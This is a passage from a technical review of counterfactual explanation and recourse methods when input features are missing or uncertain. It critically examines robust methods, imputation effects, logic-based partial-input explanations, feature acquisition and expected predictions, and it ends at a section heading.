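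An example in the paper compares six methods on 102 inputs from a radar dataset. Exact search for the closest counterfactual found points at an average distance of 2.95, but none stayed valid under every parameter change within the chosen range. All of RNCE's points did, at a distance of 6.03, and the two methods took about the same time. The paper suggests that users might therefore choose RNCE. But exact search looks for points at the decision boundary, where almost any change to the model can invalidate them. A fairer comparison would also run exact search with wider margins, up to a distance of 6.03.

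### Studies with users

None of the papers in the 2024 survey tested robustness with users. Some relevant studies have appeared since, but the main question remains open.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a model. One group received no explanation, and the others received feature importance scores, a single counterfactual point, or a range of values from the robust method of Maragno and colleagues. Only those who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. They also chose to rely on the model more often in a later task. But the differences between the types of explanation were not significant, so the paper's claim that ranges are clearly superior is too strong.

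In half of the trials in that later task, the researchers hid three of the ten features from the participants. The groups relied on the model at similar rates in those trials. Only the participants faced this uncertainty, since the model still had every feature. No participant acted on a recommendation or found out that one had failed.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven standard measures with ratings from 167 people. Across 85 counterfactuals, distance, the number of changed features and closeness to real data had almost no correlation with overall ratings. The correlations differed between datasets. On mushroom data, the researchers interpret them as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But the rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they do not mention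 reversing it, so people may have preferred more and larger changes. The sample was large enough to reliably detect only strong correlations within each dataset.

Cost and validity can still matter despite their low correlations with ratings, because people rating an explanation cannot tell whether its advice would work for an applicant whose record is wrong. A more direct study would give participants advice based on incomplete information, let some of it fail, and measure whether they would accept a larger change to reduce the risk of failure.

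## Do robust methods do better than non-robust ones on incomplete inputs?

The most direct evidence comes from Leofante and colleagues, who in April 2026 compared ten methods on records with missing values. The five robust methods gave valid recourse more often than the five non-robust ones. With one value missing, median recourse validity was 0.856 for the robust methods and 0.713 for the non-robust ones. But all ten often failed, and the choice of imputation method frequently made more difference than whether the counterfactual method was robust.

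The five robust methods were designed to handle changes to the model, not uncertain features. Leofante and colleagues tested them because a counterfactual that stays valid when the model changes might also stay valid when the input contains an error.

### How the five robust methods work

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail a test that MCER, RNCE and PROPLACE share. The test lets every model parameter shift by up to a limit κ in either direction and computes the lowest score that a counterfactual point could receive. For a ReLU network, an integer-programming solver does this calculation. If the lowest score is high enough for acceptance, the point passes, and no retraining that keeps every parameter within κ of its current value can invalidate it.

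The three methods look for such a point in different places. MCER starts with MCE, the exact search that Mohammadi and colleagues developed, and applies the test to the closest counterfactual point. If that point fails, MCER searches further past the decision boundary until a point passes or it runs out of attempts. If it runs out of attempts, it returns the last point it found, so its result is not always robust. In the example that Jiang and colleagues give for the RobustX library, only 64.8% of MCER's points passed the test.

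RNCE returns the nearest training example in the desired class that passes. It can also move from that example back towards the person in small steps and keep the closest point that still passes. It always finds an answer if at least one training example passes, but a larger κ can slow the search. On home-equity credit data, one version of RNCE took 33 seconds for 20 people at a low κ and 671 seconds at a higher one.

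PROPLACE combines the test with a plausibility requirement. It finds several of the nearest training examples that pass, then searches only among weighted averages of these examples and the person's own features. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* solves this problem with the same alternation that Maragno and colleagues use for errors in the features, except that the list contains shifted models instead of perturbations of the features. The plausibility requirement moves the points farther from the person's features. On the home-equity data, PROPLACE's points had an average distance of 0.057 and an average Local Outlier Factor of 1.04, close to that of a typical record. A version of MCER had a smaller average distance, 0.044, but its points were outliers, with a factor of 2.48.

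STCE uses a different test, based on the model's scores near the counterfactual point. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, draw *k* random points *x*ᵢ around *x'* and calculate

(1/*k*) · Σ (*m*(*x*ᵢ) − |*m*(*x'*) − *m*(*x*ᵢ)|),

where *m* is the model's predicted probability of the desired class. The result is high if the model is confident throughout the neighbourhood and its scores vary little. A point passes if the result is above a chosen threshold. Hamman and colleagues drew 1,000 points with a standard deviation of 0.1, on features scaled to between 0 and 1. For a related measure, they proved that a high value makes a point likely to stay valid after retraining. The proof assumes that the new model's average score near the point stays close to the old model's. The simpler measure above has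 no such guarantee. Like RNCE, STCE picks its counterfactual points from the training data.

APAS, called APΔS in the comparison of model changes, tests a random sample of parameter shifts instead of using an exact test. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that deciding whether any bounded parameter shift can invalidate a point is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, so exact tests are unlikely to work for large networks. Sampling takes much less computation, but it can miss a rare shift that invalidates the point. If 300 random shifts all leave a point valid, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such shifts would invalidate it.

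### Why protection against model changes might help with missing values

All five methods tend to place the counterfactual point *x'* some way past the decision boundary. As shown earlier, an applicant with an input error *e* ends at *x'* − *e*, so any margin around *x'* keeps some errors from moving the applicant back across the boundary.

In the running example, suppose each of the two weights, both currently 1, may shift by up to 0.1 while the threshold stays at 4. In the worst case, both weights fall to 0.9, so the features must sum to at least 4 / 0.9, or about 4.44. The counterfactual point moves from (2, 2) to about (2.22, 2.22). If the lender fills in 2 for the first feature of the applicant at (1, 1), the method recommends a total increase of about 1.44 from (2, 1). The applicant ends with a sum of about 3.44, and the classifier still rejects them because the margin covers only about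 0.44 of the shortfall of 1 caused by the wrong fill-in value.

Allowing the weights to shift by 0.2 would have been enough here, because it raises the required sum to 5. But a lender that chooses κ by looking at how much its model changes between versions has no reason to arrive at that number. Jiang and colleagues looked for the smallest κ at which every counterfactual in a validation set survived retraining, and on three of their four datasets it was 0.02. In the running example, this would raise the required sum only to 4.08. (The same κ can produce a larger margin in a neural network, where shifts in successive layers add up.)

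The two kinds of error also depend on different quantities. For a linear classifier, shifting each weight by up to κ can lower the score of *x'* by at most

κ · (|*x'*₁| + |*x'*₂| + …),

while an error *e* in the features lowers it by *w* · *e*. The first amount depends on how large the feature values at the counterfactual point are. The second depends on the weights and on how wrong the record is. A method that guards against model changes therefore gives no extra protection to a feature because its value is missing.

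The first amount can change even when the applicant and the classifier stay the same. Suppose the lender stores each feature as its difference from 2. The classifier then accepts anyone whose stored values sum to at least 0, and the point (2, 2) becomes (0, 0). Changing the weights doesn't affect the score of a point whose values are all zero, so (0, 0) passes the test with no margin, even though an imputation error of 1 is as harmful as before.

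These calculations fit Maragno and colleagues' result that the two kinds of robustness are in general distinct for linear models. Marzari and colleagues found that even a guarantee for one kind of model change does not always hold for another. STCE's theory covers changes that keep a model's predictions similar on average, however much its parameters move, whereas MCER, RNCE and PROPLACE cover bounded parameter shifts. Some changes belong to only one of these groups, so a guarantee for one group may not hold for the other.

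A second reason to expect some benefit is that the closest counterfactual is usually on the decision boundary, while a plausible one, resembling a real accepted person, is often well inside the accepted region. Jiang and colleagues compared exact search, which finds the closest counterfactual, with choosing the nearest training example on census, reoffending and two credit datasets. After retraining, 22% to 63% of the exact-search points were still valid, compared with 36% to 89% of the nearest training examples. The training examples did better on all four datasets, although neither method accounts for retraining.

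Plausibility is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness to retraining. In tests by Hamman and colleagues on home-equity data, only 51% of the nearest training examples remained valid after retraining from new starting weights, compared with 84% of those that also passed the stability test. Conversely, in experiments by Jiang and colleagues, at least 99% of ROAR's points remained valid after retraining, but their average Local Outlier Factors ranged from 7 to 23, which makes them extremely unusual.

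### How the comparison worked

Leofante and colleagues used data on wine quality, diabetes, concrete strength and power plant output. The datasets have 4 to 11 features, all continuous and scaled to between 0 and 1. For each dataset, they trained a two-layer ReLU network on 80% of the records and picked 100 of the rest at random. They deleted one, two or three values completely at random from each of these 100 records and filled the gaps by mean, nearest-neighbour or MICE imputation. The target class was always the opposite of the one the network predicted for the complete record.

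Besides the five robust methods, the comparison covered five that it labelled non-robust:

- MCE, the exact search for the closest counterfactual point
- the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues
- KDTreeNNCE, which returns the nearest training example in the desired class
- binary linear search (BLS), which picks a random training example in the desired class and searches along the line towards it for the closest valid point
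- ARMIN, which looks for an action that works for most of several completions

ARMIN generates its own completions with MICE, so it has results for only one type of imputation.

With three values missing, median recourse validity fell to 0.703 for the robust methods and 0.589 for the non-robust ones, and the gap between them narrowed from 14 percentage points to 11. Leofante and colleagues report that both gaps are statistically significant (*p* = 0.000082 and 0.0026). Even with one value missing, the best methods had a recourse validity of only about 80% in some settings.

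Nine of the ten methods always returned a counterfactual point in the desired class, and the gradient search did so for 85% of records on average. But the actions often did not take the original records into that class, which caused almost all of these failures.

The table shows recourse validity when two values are missing and are imputed with MICE. Leofante and colleagues chose the concrete data to represent the wine and diabetes data because results on all three were similar. Results on the power plant data were different.

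| Method | How it chooses the counterfactual point | Concrete | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| STCE | Scores nearby are high and steady | 93% | 63% |
| APAS | Valid under a sample of model changes | 86% | 60% |
| PROPLACE | Plausible, and valid under all bounded changes | 85% | 54% |
| RNCE | Training example valid under all bounded changes | 80% | 53% |
| MCER | Exact search, repeated with a wider margin | 64% | 53% |
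| ARMIN | The action works for most completions | 79% | 75% |
| Wachter and colleagues | Gradient search | 78% | 43% |
| KDTreeNNCE | Nearest training example | 68% | 53% |
| BLS | On the line to a random training example | 66% | 62% |
| MCE | Exact search for the closest point | 53% | 51% |

On the concrete data, the robust methods average 82% and the non-robust methods 69%. On the power plant data, both groups average 57%. Leaving out ARMIN lowers the non-robust average to 52%, which puts the robust methods ahead by only about 4 points.

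### The imputation method often matters more

Four of the methods illustrate how much depends on the way the gaps are filled. "Neighbours" stands for nearest-neighbour imputation.

| Method | Concrete, neighbours | Concrete, MICE | Concrete, mean | Power, neighbours | Power, MICE | Power, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAS | 93% | 86% | 78% | 71% | 60% | 35% |
| RNCE | 89% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 53% | 30% |
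| KDTreeNNCE | 80% | 68% | 62% | 62% | 53% | 28% |
| BLS | 72% | 66% | 53% | 82% | 62% | 33% |

Switching from mean to nearest-neighbour imputation adds 15 to 19 points on the concrete data and 34 to 49 points on the power plant data. Switching from KDTreeNNCE to RNCE adds only 8 to 12 points on the concrete data and at most 3 on the power plant data. This second gain comes from RNCE's robustness test, because without the test RNCE would choose the nearest training example, as KDTreeNNCE does.

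MCE and MCER are a similar pair, in which MCER repeats MCE's exact search until the point passes the robustness test. With MICE, this raised recourse validity from 53% to 64% on the concrete data and from 51% to 53% on the power plant data. KDTreeNNCE, which takes the nearest training example and makes no allowance for error, gave valid recourse at least as often as MCER with either MICE or nearest-neighbour imputation, although it required larger changes on the concrete data.

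With nearest-neighbour imputation on the power plant data, BLS reached a recourse validity of 82%, compared with 77% for STCE, the best of the robust methods. A difference of 5 points on 100 records could be due to chance, and BLS had a higher average cost (0.69 compared with 0.61). Even so, BLS searches towards a random training example, so it should have done clearly worse if protection against model changes mattered most. It did do clearly worse on the concrete data, where it reached 72% at a cost of 1.02, while STCE reached 95% at a cost of 0.70.

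### Why the power plant data are harder

Leofante and colleagues attribute the poor results on the power plant data to the distribution of the data, and recommend tuning each method's settings for each dataset. The number of features is a simpler explanation and probably accounts for much of the difference. Deleting two values removes half of a record in the power plant data, which have four features, but only a quarter in the concrete data, which have eight. Comparing datasets at the same share of missing values would separate this effect from other differences between them.

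With mean imputation on the power plant data, recourse validity was far below the one half we would expect if the guesses were too high as often as too low. But mean imputation pulls every record towards the middle of the data. Suppose the average of the first feature in the running example is 2. For the applicant at (1, 1), filling in 2 raises the sum and makes the applicant appear closer to acceptance than they are. Someone at (3, 3) is accepted, so the recommended change would be one that leads to rejection. Filling in 2 lowers this person's sum and makes them appear closer to rejection than they are. The recommended change is too small in both cases, although the first guess is too high and the second too low.

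Some imputed records may even have crossed the boundary already, in which case the method can recommend no change. The gradient search results on the power plant data also support this explanation. With nearest-neighbour imputation, the search found a valid counterfactual point for 65% of records, and its recourse validity was 45%. With mean imputation, it found one for 93% of records, but its recourse validity was 28%. Mean imputation apparently made the desired class easier to reach from the imputed record but harder to reach from the true one.

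A margin designed for model changes did little here because imputation had shifted the records in an unfavourable direction, often by more than the margin. A better estimate of the missing values removes part of the shift for every method, without requiring anyone to make a larger change to compensate for the lender's error.

### Cost and plausibility

Leofante and colleagues found no clear difference in cost between the robust and non-robust groups, but the non-robust group is too varied for this to show that robustness adds no cost. On the concrete data with MICE, two non-robust methods, MCE and BLS, had average costs of 0.35 and 1.03. Across all the researchers' settings, every robust method had a higher cost than MCE.

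Among the robust methods, higher validity usually came with higher cost. In the same setting, MCER had the lowest cost (0.36) and the lowest validity (64%), while STCE had the highest cost (0.73) and the highest validity (93%). Allowing for model changes can still be worthwhile. RNCE, which does this, had an average cost of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for KDTreeNNCE, and its recourse validity was 12 points higher.

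A non-robust search with an adjustable margin might do just as well at the same cost. The comparison does not include one, but Leofante and colleagues did vary the settings of the gradient search, and both a wider margin and larger search steps increased its recourse validity. The weight on cost, λ, had little influence. On the concrete data, recourse validity stayed high even with λ at 0.98, where 1 would mean considering only cost, and lowering λ below 0.8 made no further difference.

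The stopping rule is the likely reason, because the search usually stops before it reaches the balance between cost and validity that λ determines. This fits the finding that λ helped raise validity only when the required margin was at least 0.5, because a margin that wide would make the search run longer.

Most of the robust methods also produced plausible points. On the power plant data with MICE, the average negative Local Outlier Factor was between −1.03 and −1.06 for STCE, APAS, RNCE and PROPLACE, where −1 indicates a typical record. MCER's was −1.76. Leofante and colleagues see these results as support for a link between robustness and plausibility, but RNCE and STCE select training examples, and PROPLACE searches near them, so their points are plausible by design. MCER, which allows for model changes but does not require plausibility, often produced unusual points, while KDTreeNNCE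 produced typical points without allowing for model changes.

### ARMIN and the meaning of "robust"

ARMIN is the only method in the comparison designed to allow for missing values, but the comparison labels it non-robust because it doesn't allow for changes to the model. Counting it as robust would have made the robust group look better, especially on the power plant data. With MICE, ARMIN reached 75% there, while none of the other nine methods exceeded 63%.

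On the concrete data, ARMIN's recourse validity was 79%, about the same as RNCE's 80%, but its average cost was 0.31, compared with 0.67 for RNCE. One would expect ARMIN's cost to be lower, because it requires a larger change only if the completions disagree about how much is needed, while RNCE requires every counterfactual point to withstand the same changes to the model, whatever is missing from the record.

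Some of this reduction may be due to the reported cost measure, which mixes the effort required with the imputation error. ARMIN's cost of 0.31 is even lower than the 0.35 for MCE, which finds the closest counterfactual point to the imputed record and doesn't have to satisfy several completions. The average size of the recommended actions would show more clearly how much less effort ARMIN's recommendations require.

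ARMIN's recourse validity also varied much less between the two datasets than that of the robust methods. It fell from 79% to 75%, while STCE fell from 93% to 63% and RNCE from 80% to 53%. Unlike a method designed for robustness to model changes, a method designed to reach a success rate has to widen its margin when the missing values are harder to predict. If Leofante and colleagues used Kanamori and colleagues' target of 75% of completions, ARMIN came close to it on both datasets, but two results are too few to show that it would do so in general.

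ARMIN's weakness was that its points were the least plausible in the comparison, averaging −1.40 on the concrete data, compared with −1.09 for RNCE. Leofante and colleagues suspect that requiring validity across several completions leads to unusual points, but the underlying search may matter more. ARMIN, like MCER, looks for the easiest change that meets its condition, without checking whether the result resembles real data. When Jiang and colleagues made a version of MCER guard against larger parameter shifts on home-equity data, the average Local Outlier Factor rose from 1.94 to 3.04, although no values were missing. Adding a plausibility requirement like PROPLACE's would show whether ARMIN's success depends on these unusual points.

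STCE is also hard to classify. It was developed for model changes, but its test adds random noise to the counterfactual's features, much as PROBE does. With MICE, it had the highest recourse validity of the five robust methods on both datasets. Testing against feature noise may prepare a method better for missing values than testing against shifts in the model's parameters. But STCE could also have done better only because it goes further past the boundary, since its cost on the concrete data was the highest of the five.

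### How far the results can be trusted

The small *p*-values exaggerate the strength of the evidence. The statistical test treats the scores from different methods, datasets and types of imputation as independent, but all the methods ran on the same 100 records per dataset and the same network, and each method contributed several scores. An unusual network or batch of records would affect many scores at once.

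Counting each method only once gives a more cautious answer. On the concrete data with MICE, the robust method has the higher recourse validity in 21 of the 25 possible pairings of a robust method with a non-robust one. Randomly assigning the two labels to the ten methods would produce a result at least this lopsided about 10% of the time. Even if every robust method had beaten every non-robust one, the *p*-value would be no lower than 0.008. Ten methods are too few to establish a general difference between two such varied groups, although the pairs that share a search method suggest that the allowance itself helps somewhat.

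The choice of methods limits the conclusion further. The comparison includes none of the methods that allow for errors in the features, such as those of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Maragno and colleagues, or Pawelczyk and colleagues, which would have been a more natural test of whether robustness helps when the features are uncertain. Leofante and colleagues left out the RobustX methods that solve specialised problems and need additional inputs. That description fits two of the four robust methods they omitted, which work with several models at once. It is less clear why they omitted ROAR and DiverseRobustCE. Leofante and Potyka designed the latter to keep explanations stable when the input changes.

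Jiang and colleagues note that their interval test could instead give intervals to the features and keep the model's parameters fixed. They suggest using this version to check whether a counterfactual stays valid when it is carried out imprecisely. On an incomplete record, the missing feature would get a wide interval and the others none, so the test would guard against error in the missing feature's value. Comparing this version with the original, when both recommend changes of equal size, would show how much a method gains from guarding against uncertainty in the input rather than in the model.

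The experiment covered only values missing completely at random. When people hide unfavourable values, even nearest-neighbour imputation and MICE tend to fill in numbers that are too favourable, as mean imputation did on the power plant data, where the robust methods' advantage was small. The results therefore give little reason to expect protection against model changes to make up for values people leave out on purpose.

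## Can an explanation be computed from uncertain features without filling them in?

Leofante and colleagues end their comparison by calling for methods that "reason natively about uncertainty over input features", but they don't describe such a method. A 2020 review of the field, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, had already listed missing feature values among the open challenges.

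A native method would need the model to classify the incomplete input directly, and an explanation that covers the possible values of the missing feature. It should also tell people when the missing value matters. Suppose the applicant (–, 1) can change only the second feature, and the lender knows that the first is between 0.5 and 2. The sum is then between 1.5 and 3, so the model rejects the applicant whatever the first feature is. A native method would answer, "You would be accepted if the second feature rose by 3 minus the first. If the first is between 0.5 and 2, a rise of 2.5 always works. If it is at least 1, a rise of 2 is enough."

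This answer can be computed without filling in a number. Like CEPIA's list of options, it lets applicants use a value they haven't disclosed. But someone who doesn't know the value, like the plant operator with a broken sensor, can still use the rise of 2.5.

### Does sampling many completions count?

ARMIN tests each action on many completions of the record at once, so its advice is not based on a single completed input. It takes the desired class as given, but it could also produce a verdict by counting how many completions the classifier accepts. In that sense, sampling is an approximate form of native reasoning.

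However, a sample can't show that advice *always* works. If an action fails for 1% of the possible values, there is a 37% chance that 100 random completions include none of them. The completions also come from an imputation model, so that model's errors carry over into the advice.

For a linear classifier, finding the exact answer takes less work than sampling. One calculation gives the lowest possible score, and that score determines which actions always work. Exact reasoning is harder for other classifiers because an unfavourable value can be anywhere in the range.

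### Reasoning about every completion

Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023), in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, use logic to cover all completions without listing them. They add an extra symbol, "unspecified", to the possible values of each feature. A complete input *v* is covered by a partial input *z* if the two agree wherever *z* has a value. The generalised classifier then returns a set of classes instead of one:

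κ'(*z*) = { κ(*v*) : *v* is a complete input covered by *z* },

where κ is the ordinary classifier. A continuous feature has infinitely many completions, so the method asks a solver one question per class: does any completion belong to this class? For decision trees, answering takes little time.

In the running example, the set of possible classes is {reject} if the missing value lies between 0.5 and 2, and {reject, accept} if it lies between 0 and 4. Béjar and colleagues exclude the case where every class is possible, because the known features then rule out no class. With only two classes, the method can therefore explain a decision only if the missing value cannot change it.

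When there are more than two classes, narrowing the prediction to some of them can still be informative. One of the paper's examples is a decision tree that sorts fever patients into four classes, from "dengue probable" to "non-dengue probable". One patient is missing a neutrophil count and a temperature reading, but every way of filling them in leads to one of the two dengue classes. The user can ask for an explanation of that pair of classes, written *T*.

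The method offers two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of known features whose values guarantee a class in *T*. For the fever patient, the platelet count and the white blood cell count are enough. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set *Y* of known features whose release makes a class outside *T* possible:

there is an input *x* with κ(*x*) ∉ *T* that agrees with *z* on every known feature outside *Y*.

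The algorithm finds one by starting with all known features in *Y* and trying to remove them one at a time. It keeps a removal if the solver can still find such an *x*. This takes one query per known feature, and the missing features stay free throughout. Béjar and colleagues prove that missing values therefore don't raise the computational complexity of finding an explanation.

This approach gives only a weak guarantee, because the solver may choose the missing values as well as the changes. For the fever patient, the platelet count alone is a contrastive explanation. But the change that Béjar and colleagues describe needs both a platelet count above 193 and a suitable value for the unmeasured neutrophil count, such as one above 4.9.

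The explanation can even name a feature that doesn't help the person. Suppose neither feature in the running example can exceed 2.5. For the applicant (–, 1), the second feature is a contrastive explanation because (2.5, 2.5) is accepted. But if the first feature is really 1, the sum cannot exceed 3.5, so raising the second feature alone won't get the applicant accepted. This is consistent with the paper, which proves only that a contrastive explanation becomes one for the completed record after adding some of the missing features, if necessary.

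Recourse needs the stronger condition that some change to *Y* works for *every* value of the missing features. This is generally harder to establish, because the solver has to check each candidate change against all completions instead of looking for one favourable combination. The alternating method that Maragno and colleagues developed for imprecise execution could be adapted to do this by giving the box of possible errors no width for the reported features and the full range for the missing ones. The result would also include the size of each change, whereas a contrastive explanation names only features.

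Abductive explanations don't have this weakness, since they hold for every completion. They are the kind Béjar and colleagues tested, using decision trees on five datasets. The explanations needed only one or two of the four to seven known features. For example, one feature out of six guaranteed a prediction that a student would get a good grade. But the researchers treated as known exactly those features that the tree checks to reach its prediction. The missing values could not have affected the outcome, so the experiments don't show how the method performs when missing values can change the prediction.

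In a case study on meningitis, Béjar and colleagues made better use of the idea by hiding a value on purpose. A published decision tree had diagnosed meningococcal disease in a patient whose only symptom was vomiting. When they marked vomiting as unspecified, the diagnosis stayed the same, because it followed from the patient being over five, male, living in a particular zone and having no headache. The tree can therefore diagnose meningitis in someone with no symptoms. A lender could use the same test to find out whether a blank field matters before asking anyone to fill it in.

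### Treating people as regions

In 2025, Carrizosa, De Leone and Magagnini built uncertainty into the classifier in *Counterfactual explanations with the k-Nearest Neighborhood classifier and uncertain data*. A *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the *k* training records closest to an input and accepts the input if at least half of them belong to the accepted class. Carrizosa and colleagues represent the input, the training records and the counterfactual as regions instead of points. Each region, such as a box or an ellipsoid, is centred on the recorded values. The distance between two regions is the smallest distance between any point in one and any point in the other.

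This classifies an uncertain input without choosing a point inside it, but the smallest distance is an optimistic measure. The paper's general problem requires every point in the counterfactual region to have the desired class. The nearest-neighbour version checks only the class of the region as a whole, which doesn't guarantee that every point in it has that class.

Suppose a classifier with *k* = 1 has one feature and two exact training records, a rejected one at 0 and an accepted one at 4. An applicant whose value is known exactly needs at least 2 to be accepted. If the value could be off by up to 1 either way, a region centred on 2 runs from 1 to 3. It is at distance 1 from both records, and the tie counts as acceptance, but every true value between 1 and 2 is closer to the rejected record. The rule adds no margin because the uncertainty brings the region closer to both records by the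 same amount. Comparing the *largest* distance to the accepted record with the smallest distance to the rejected one would require a centre of at least 3, and every value in the region would then be accepted.

The cost has a similar problem. If the applicant's recorded value is 0, their region runs from −1 to 1 and touches the counterfactual region. The measured cost is therefore zero, even though the applicant has to move from 0 to 2.

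Uncertainty also gives a training record more influence, because its larger region is closer to the points around it. If the accepted record at 4 could be off by 1.5, its region would start at 2.5, and an applicant with an exact value would need only 1.25 to be accepted. If a training record's value were missing, its region would cover the feature's whole range, so it could affect more applicants than a record with a known value.

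The exact optimisation problem is too hard even for small datasets, so Carrizosa and colleagues use a heuristic. It starts from the closest training record that the classifier accepts, shifts it at random, and finds the neighbours of the shifted region. It then solves the smaller problem of finding the region closest to the applicant that stays nearer to those neighbours than to competing rejected records. The heuristic repeats this with larger shifts until it runs out of time.

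They tested the heuristic on ten inputs from a dataset of 506 Boston housing records, with each numerical feature uncertain by 10% of its average. In 150 seconds per run, it reduced the starting distance by between 7% and 71%, depending on the input and on *k*. When *k* was 3 or 5, runs of up to 600 seconds found even closer counterfactuals.

The optimistic distance also affects the results. With *k* = 3, adding uncertainty reduced the distance to the closest suitable training record for all ten inputs, for example from 0.45 to 0.29 for the first. A method that protected people against uncertainty would normally require larger changes from them. The experiments don't test whether the counterfactuals would work for the unknown true values inside the regions.

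### Asking for the value that matters

Covering every possible value can take more effort than finding out the right one. In the running example, advice that always works requires a rise of 2.5. If the missing value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, an applicant who supplies it needs a rise of only 1.75 on average. Asking for the value is therefore worthwhile if supplying it takes the applicant less than 0.75 units of effort.

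Galwaduge and Samarabandu's acquisition method builds on a similar trade-off. It uses the outcome's Markov blanket, which contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. These other causes become informative about the outcome only once the effect is known. Suppose that money trouble and a postal strike can both make a payment late. A lender who hears of a strike learns nothing about an applicant's finances unless the lender also knows that a payment was late, in which case the strike is a possible innocent explanation.

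The method therefore asks about the effect before its other causes. It gives each direct cause or effect of the outcome the score

(number of other causes that it would make informative + 1) / cost of asking,

and asks for the feature with the highest score. In the experiments, Galwaduge and Samarabandu set the cost at 1, 2 or 5 units, with a few basic features free. The score is optimistic, because it counts features that might offer new recommendations without checking that changing them would reverse the decision.

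A record with missing features can be classified without filling them in. For decision-tree models, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each set of known features. For neural networks, they trained a single model while hiding different features from it.

The table compares their method with DIME and two other existing acquisition methods, all of which choose features to improve predictions. Distance is the average size of the recommended change.

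| Dataset | Features available | Acquired, new method | Acquired, existing methods | Features changed, new method / DIME | Distance, new method / DIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | 13 | 3 | 7.6–8 | 1.6 / 2.4 | 0.19 / 0.24 |
| German credit | 20 | 2 | 15.1–15.9 | 1.1 / 2.1 | 0.38 / 0.25 |
| Home-equity credit | 22 | 4 | 17.6–18 | 1.6 / 2.1 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| Taiwan credit | 23 | 7 | 16.2–18 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.17 / 0.14 |
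| Census income (ACS) | 10 | 5 | 7 | 1.5 / 2.1 | 0.18 / 0.15 |
| Financial distress | 10 | 2 | 6.3–7 | too few / 2.6 | too few / 0.13 |
| Hospital readmission | 39 | 10 | 29–29.6 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 0.16 / 0.18 |

The new method's recommendations change fewer features on all six datasets where it found enough recommendations to average, partly because it has fewer known features to change. The paper describes the method's recommendations as closer to the original record in most cases, but they were the closest on three datasets and the farthest on the other three.

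The existing methods found more recommendations in total, partly by acquiring features outside the Markov blanket, which Galwaduge and Samarabandu consider less relevant to the decision. In one census example, the recommendation based on DIME's features was to raise both capital gains and capital losses, while the one based on their method's features was to move from a bachelor's to a master's degree. But changing a feature outside the blanket can still reverse the classifier's decision if the classifier uses that feature.

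The paper rules this out by assuming that an ideal model relies only on the blanket. It also assumes that the data reveal the blanket and its structure correctly, and that people can change every non-sensitive feature in it. The last assumption can fail. For example, the paper notes that people may not be able to change their length of stay in hospital.

The order of the questions mattered less than the choice of features. Picking features at random from within the blanket worked about as well on most datasets, but on the Taiwan and home-equity data it found fewer recommendations and was less accurate at some stages.

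The guarantee for advice based on partial information has the form

P(*R*(τ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

*R*(τ̂) is the share of people whose decision or advice full information would overturn, at the uncertainty threshold τ̂. Galwaduge and Samarabandu set the limit α at 20% or 30% and δ at 5%. The probability 1 − δ is taken over the random draw of the records used to choose the threshold.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the causal assumptions. If the method uses the wrong blanket, it may have to acquire more features to meet the limit, or may never meet it, but a threshold that passes is still valid. The guarantee requires future applicants to come from the same population as the test records. It also requires complete test records, so it is harder to obtain for a feature that applicants often withhold.

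On the hospital data, PROBE's recommendations met the limit at a lower acquisition cost than those of the other search methods. On the home-equity data, NICE, which looks for similar accepted records, failed to meet either limit with the decision-tree model even when every feature was known, so these failures probably came from the search rather than from missing information.

### Averaging over the missing values

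If nobody can supply the value, a model can average its predictions over the possibilities. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, define the expected prediction for known features *y* and missing features *M* as

E[*F*(*y*, *M*) | *y*],

where *F* is the classifier's output and the average is over the distribution of *M* given *y*. For the applicant (–, 1), if the blank is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, the expected prediction is a 25% chance of acceptance. Filling in the average value, 2, gives a flat rejection and hides that chance.

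Mean imputation gives the same result as averaging the predictions over all completions if the model's output is a weighted sum and the features are independent. The results differ for logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The curve flattens towards its ends, so if every completion gives a probability on the same side of 50%, filling in the mean makes the prediction too confident.

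Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the average is #P-hard for general classifiers, even when every input is equally likely. This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle. Computing the average is NP-hard for logistic regression combined with naive Bayes, a simple model that treats the features as independent within each class.

They avoid the problem by leaving the trained logistic regression as it is and learning a naive Bayes model that agrees with it on all complete inputs. Their method picks the one that best fits the feature data from infinitely many such models, and averaging then takes time proportional to the number of features. On five datasets, the method predicted more accurately than common imputation methods.

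The paper gives two naive Bayes models that match the same logistic regression on every complete input, up to rounding. But when the first of two yes/no features is missing and the second is "no", one model gives a 52% probability of the positive class and the other gives 41%, so they predict opposite classes. The averaged prediction therefore depends on what someone assumes about the missing values, as well as on the classifier.

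Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, handle more flexible models. They represent the feature distribution and the predictor as two circuits, which are networks of sums and products. If both circuits split the features into groups in the same way, the expected value of a numerical prediction can be computed in small parts, in time that grows with the product of the circuits' sizes. If they split the features differently, the problem is #P-hard again. For classification, the expected prediction can only be approximated, even when the circuits split the features in the same way.

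The same algorithm computes the variance of the prediction, which indicates how much the missing values affect it. But a guarantee based only on the mean and variance can require a larger change than necessary. In the running example, where the blank is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, a rise of 2 works for 75% of the possible values. Under Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance, guaranteeing the same 75% requires a rise of 3, which actually works for every value.

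### Can counterfactuals be built on averaged predictions?

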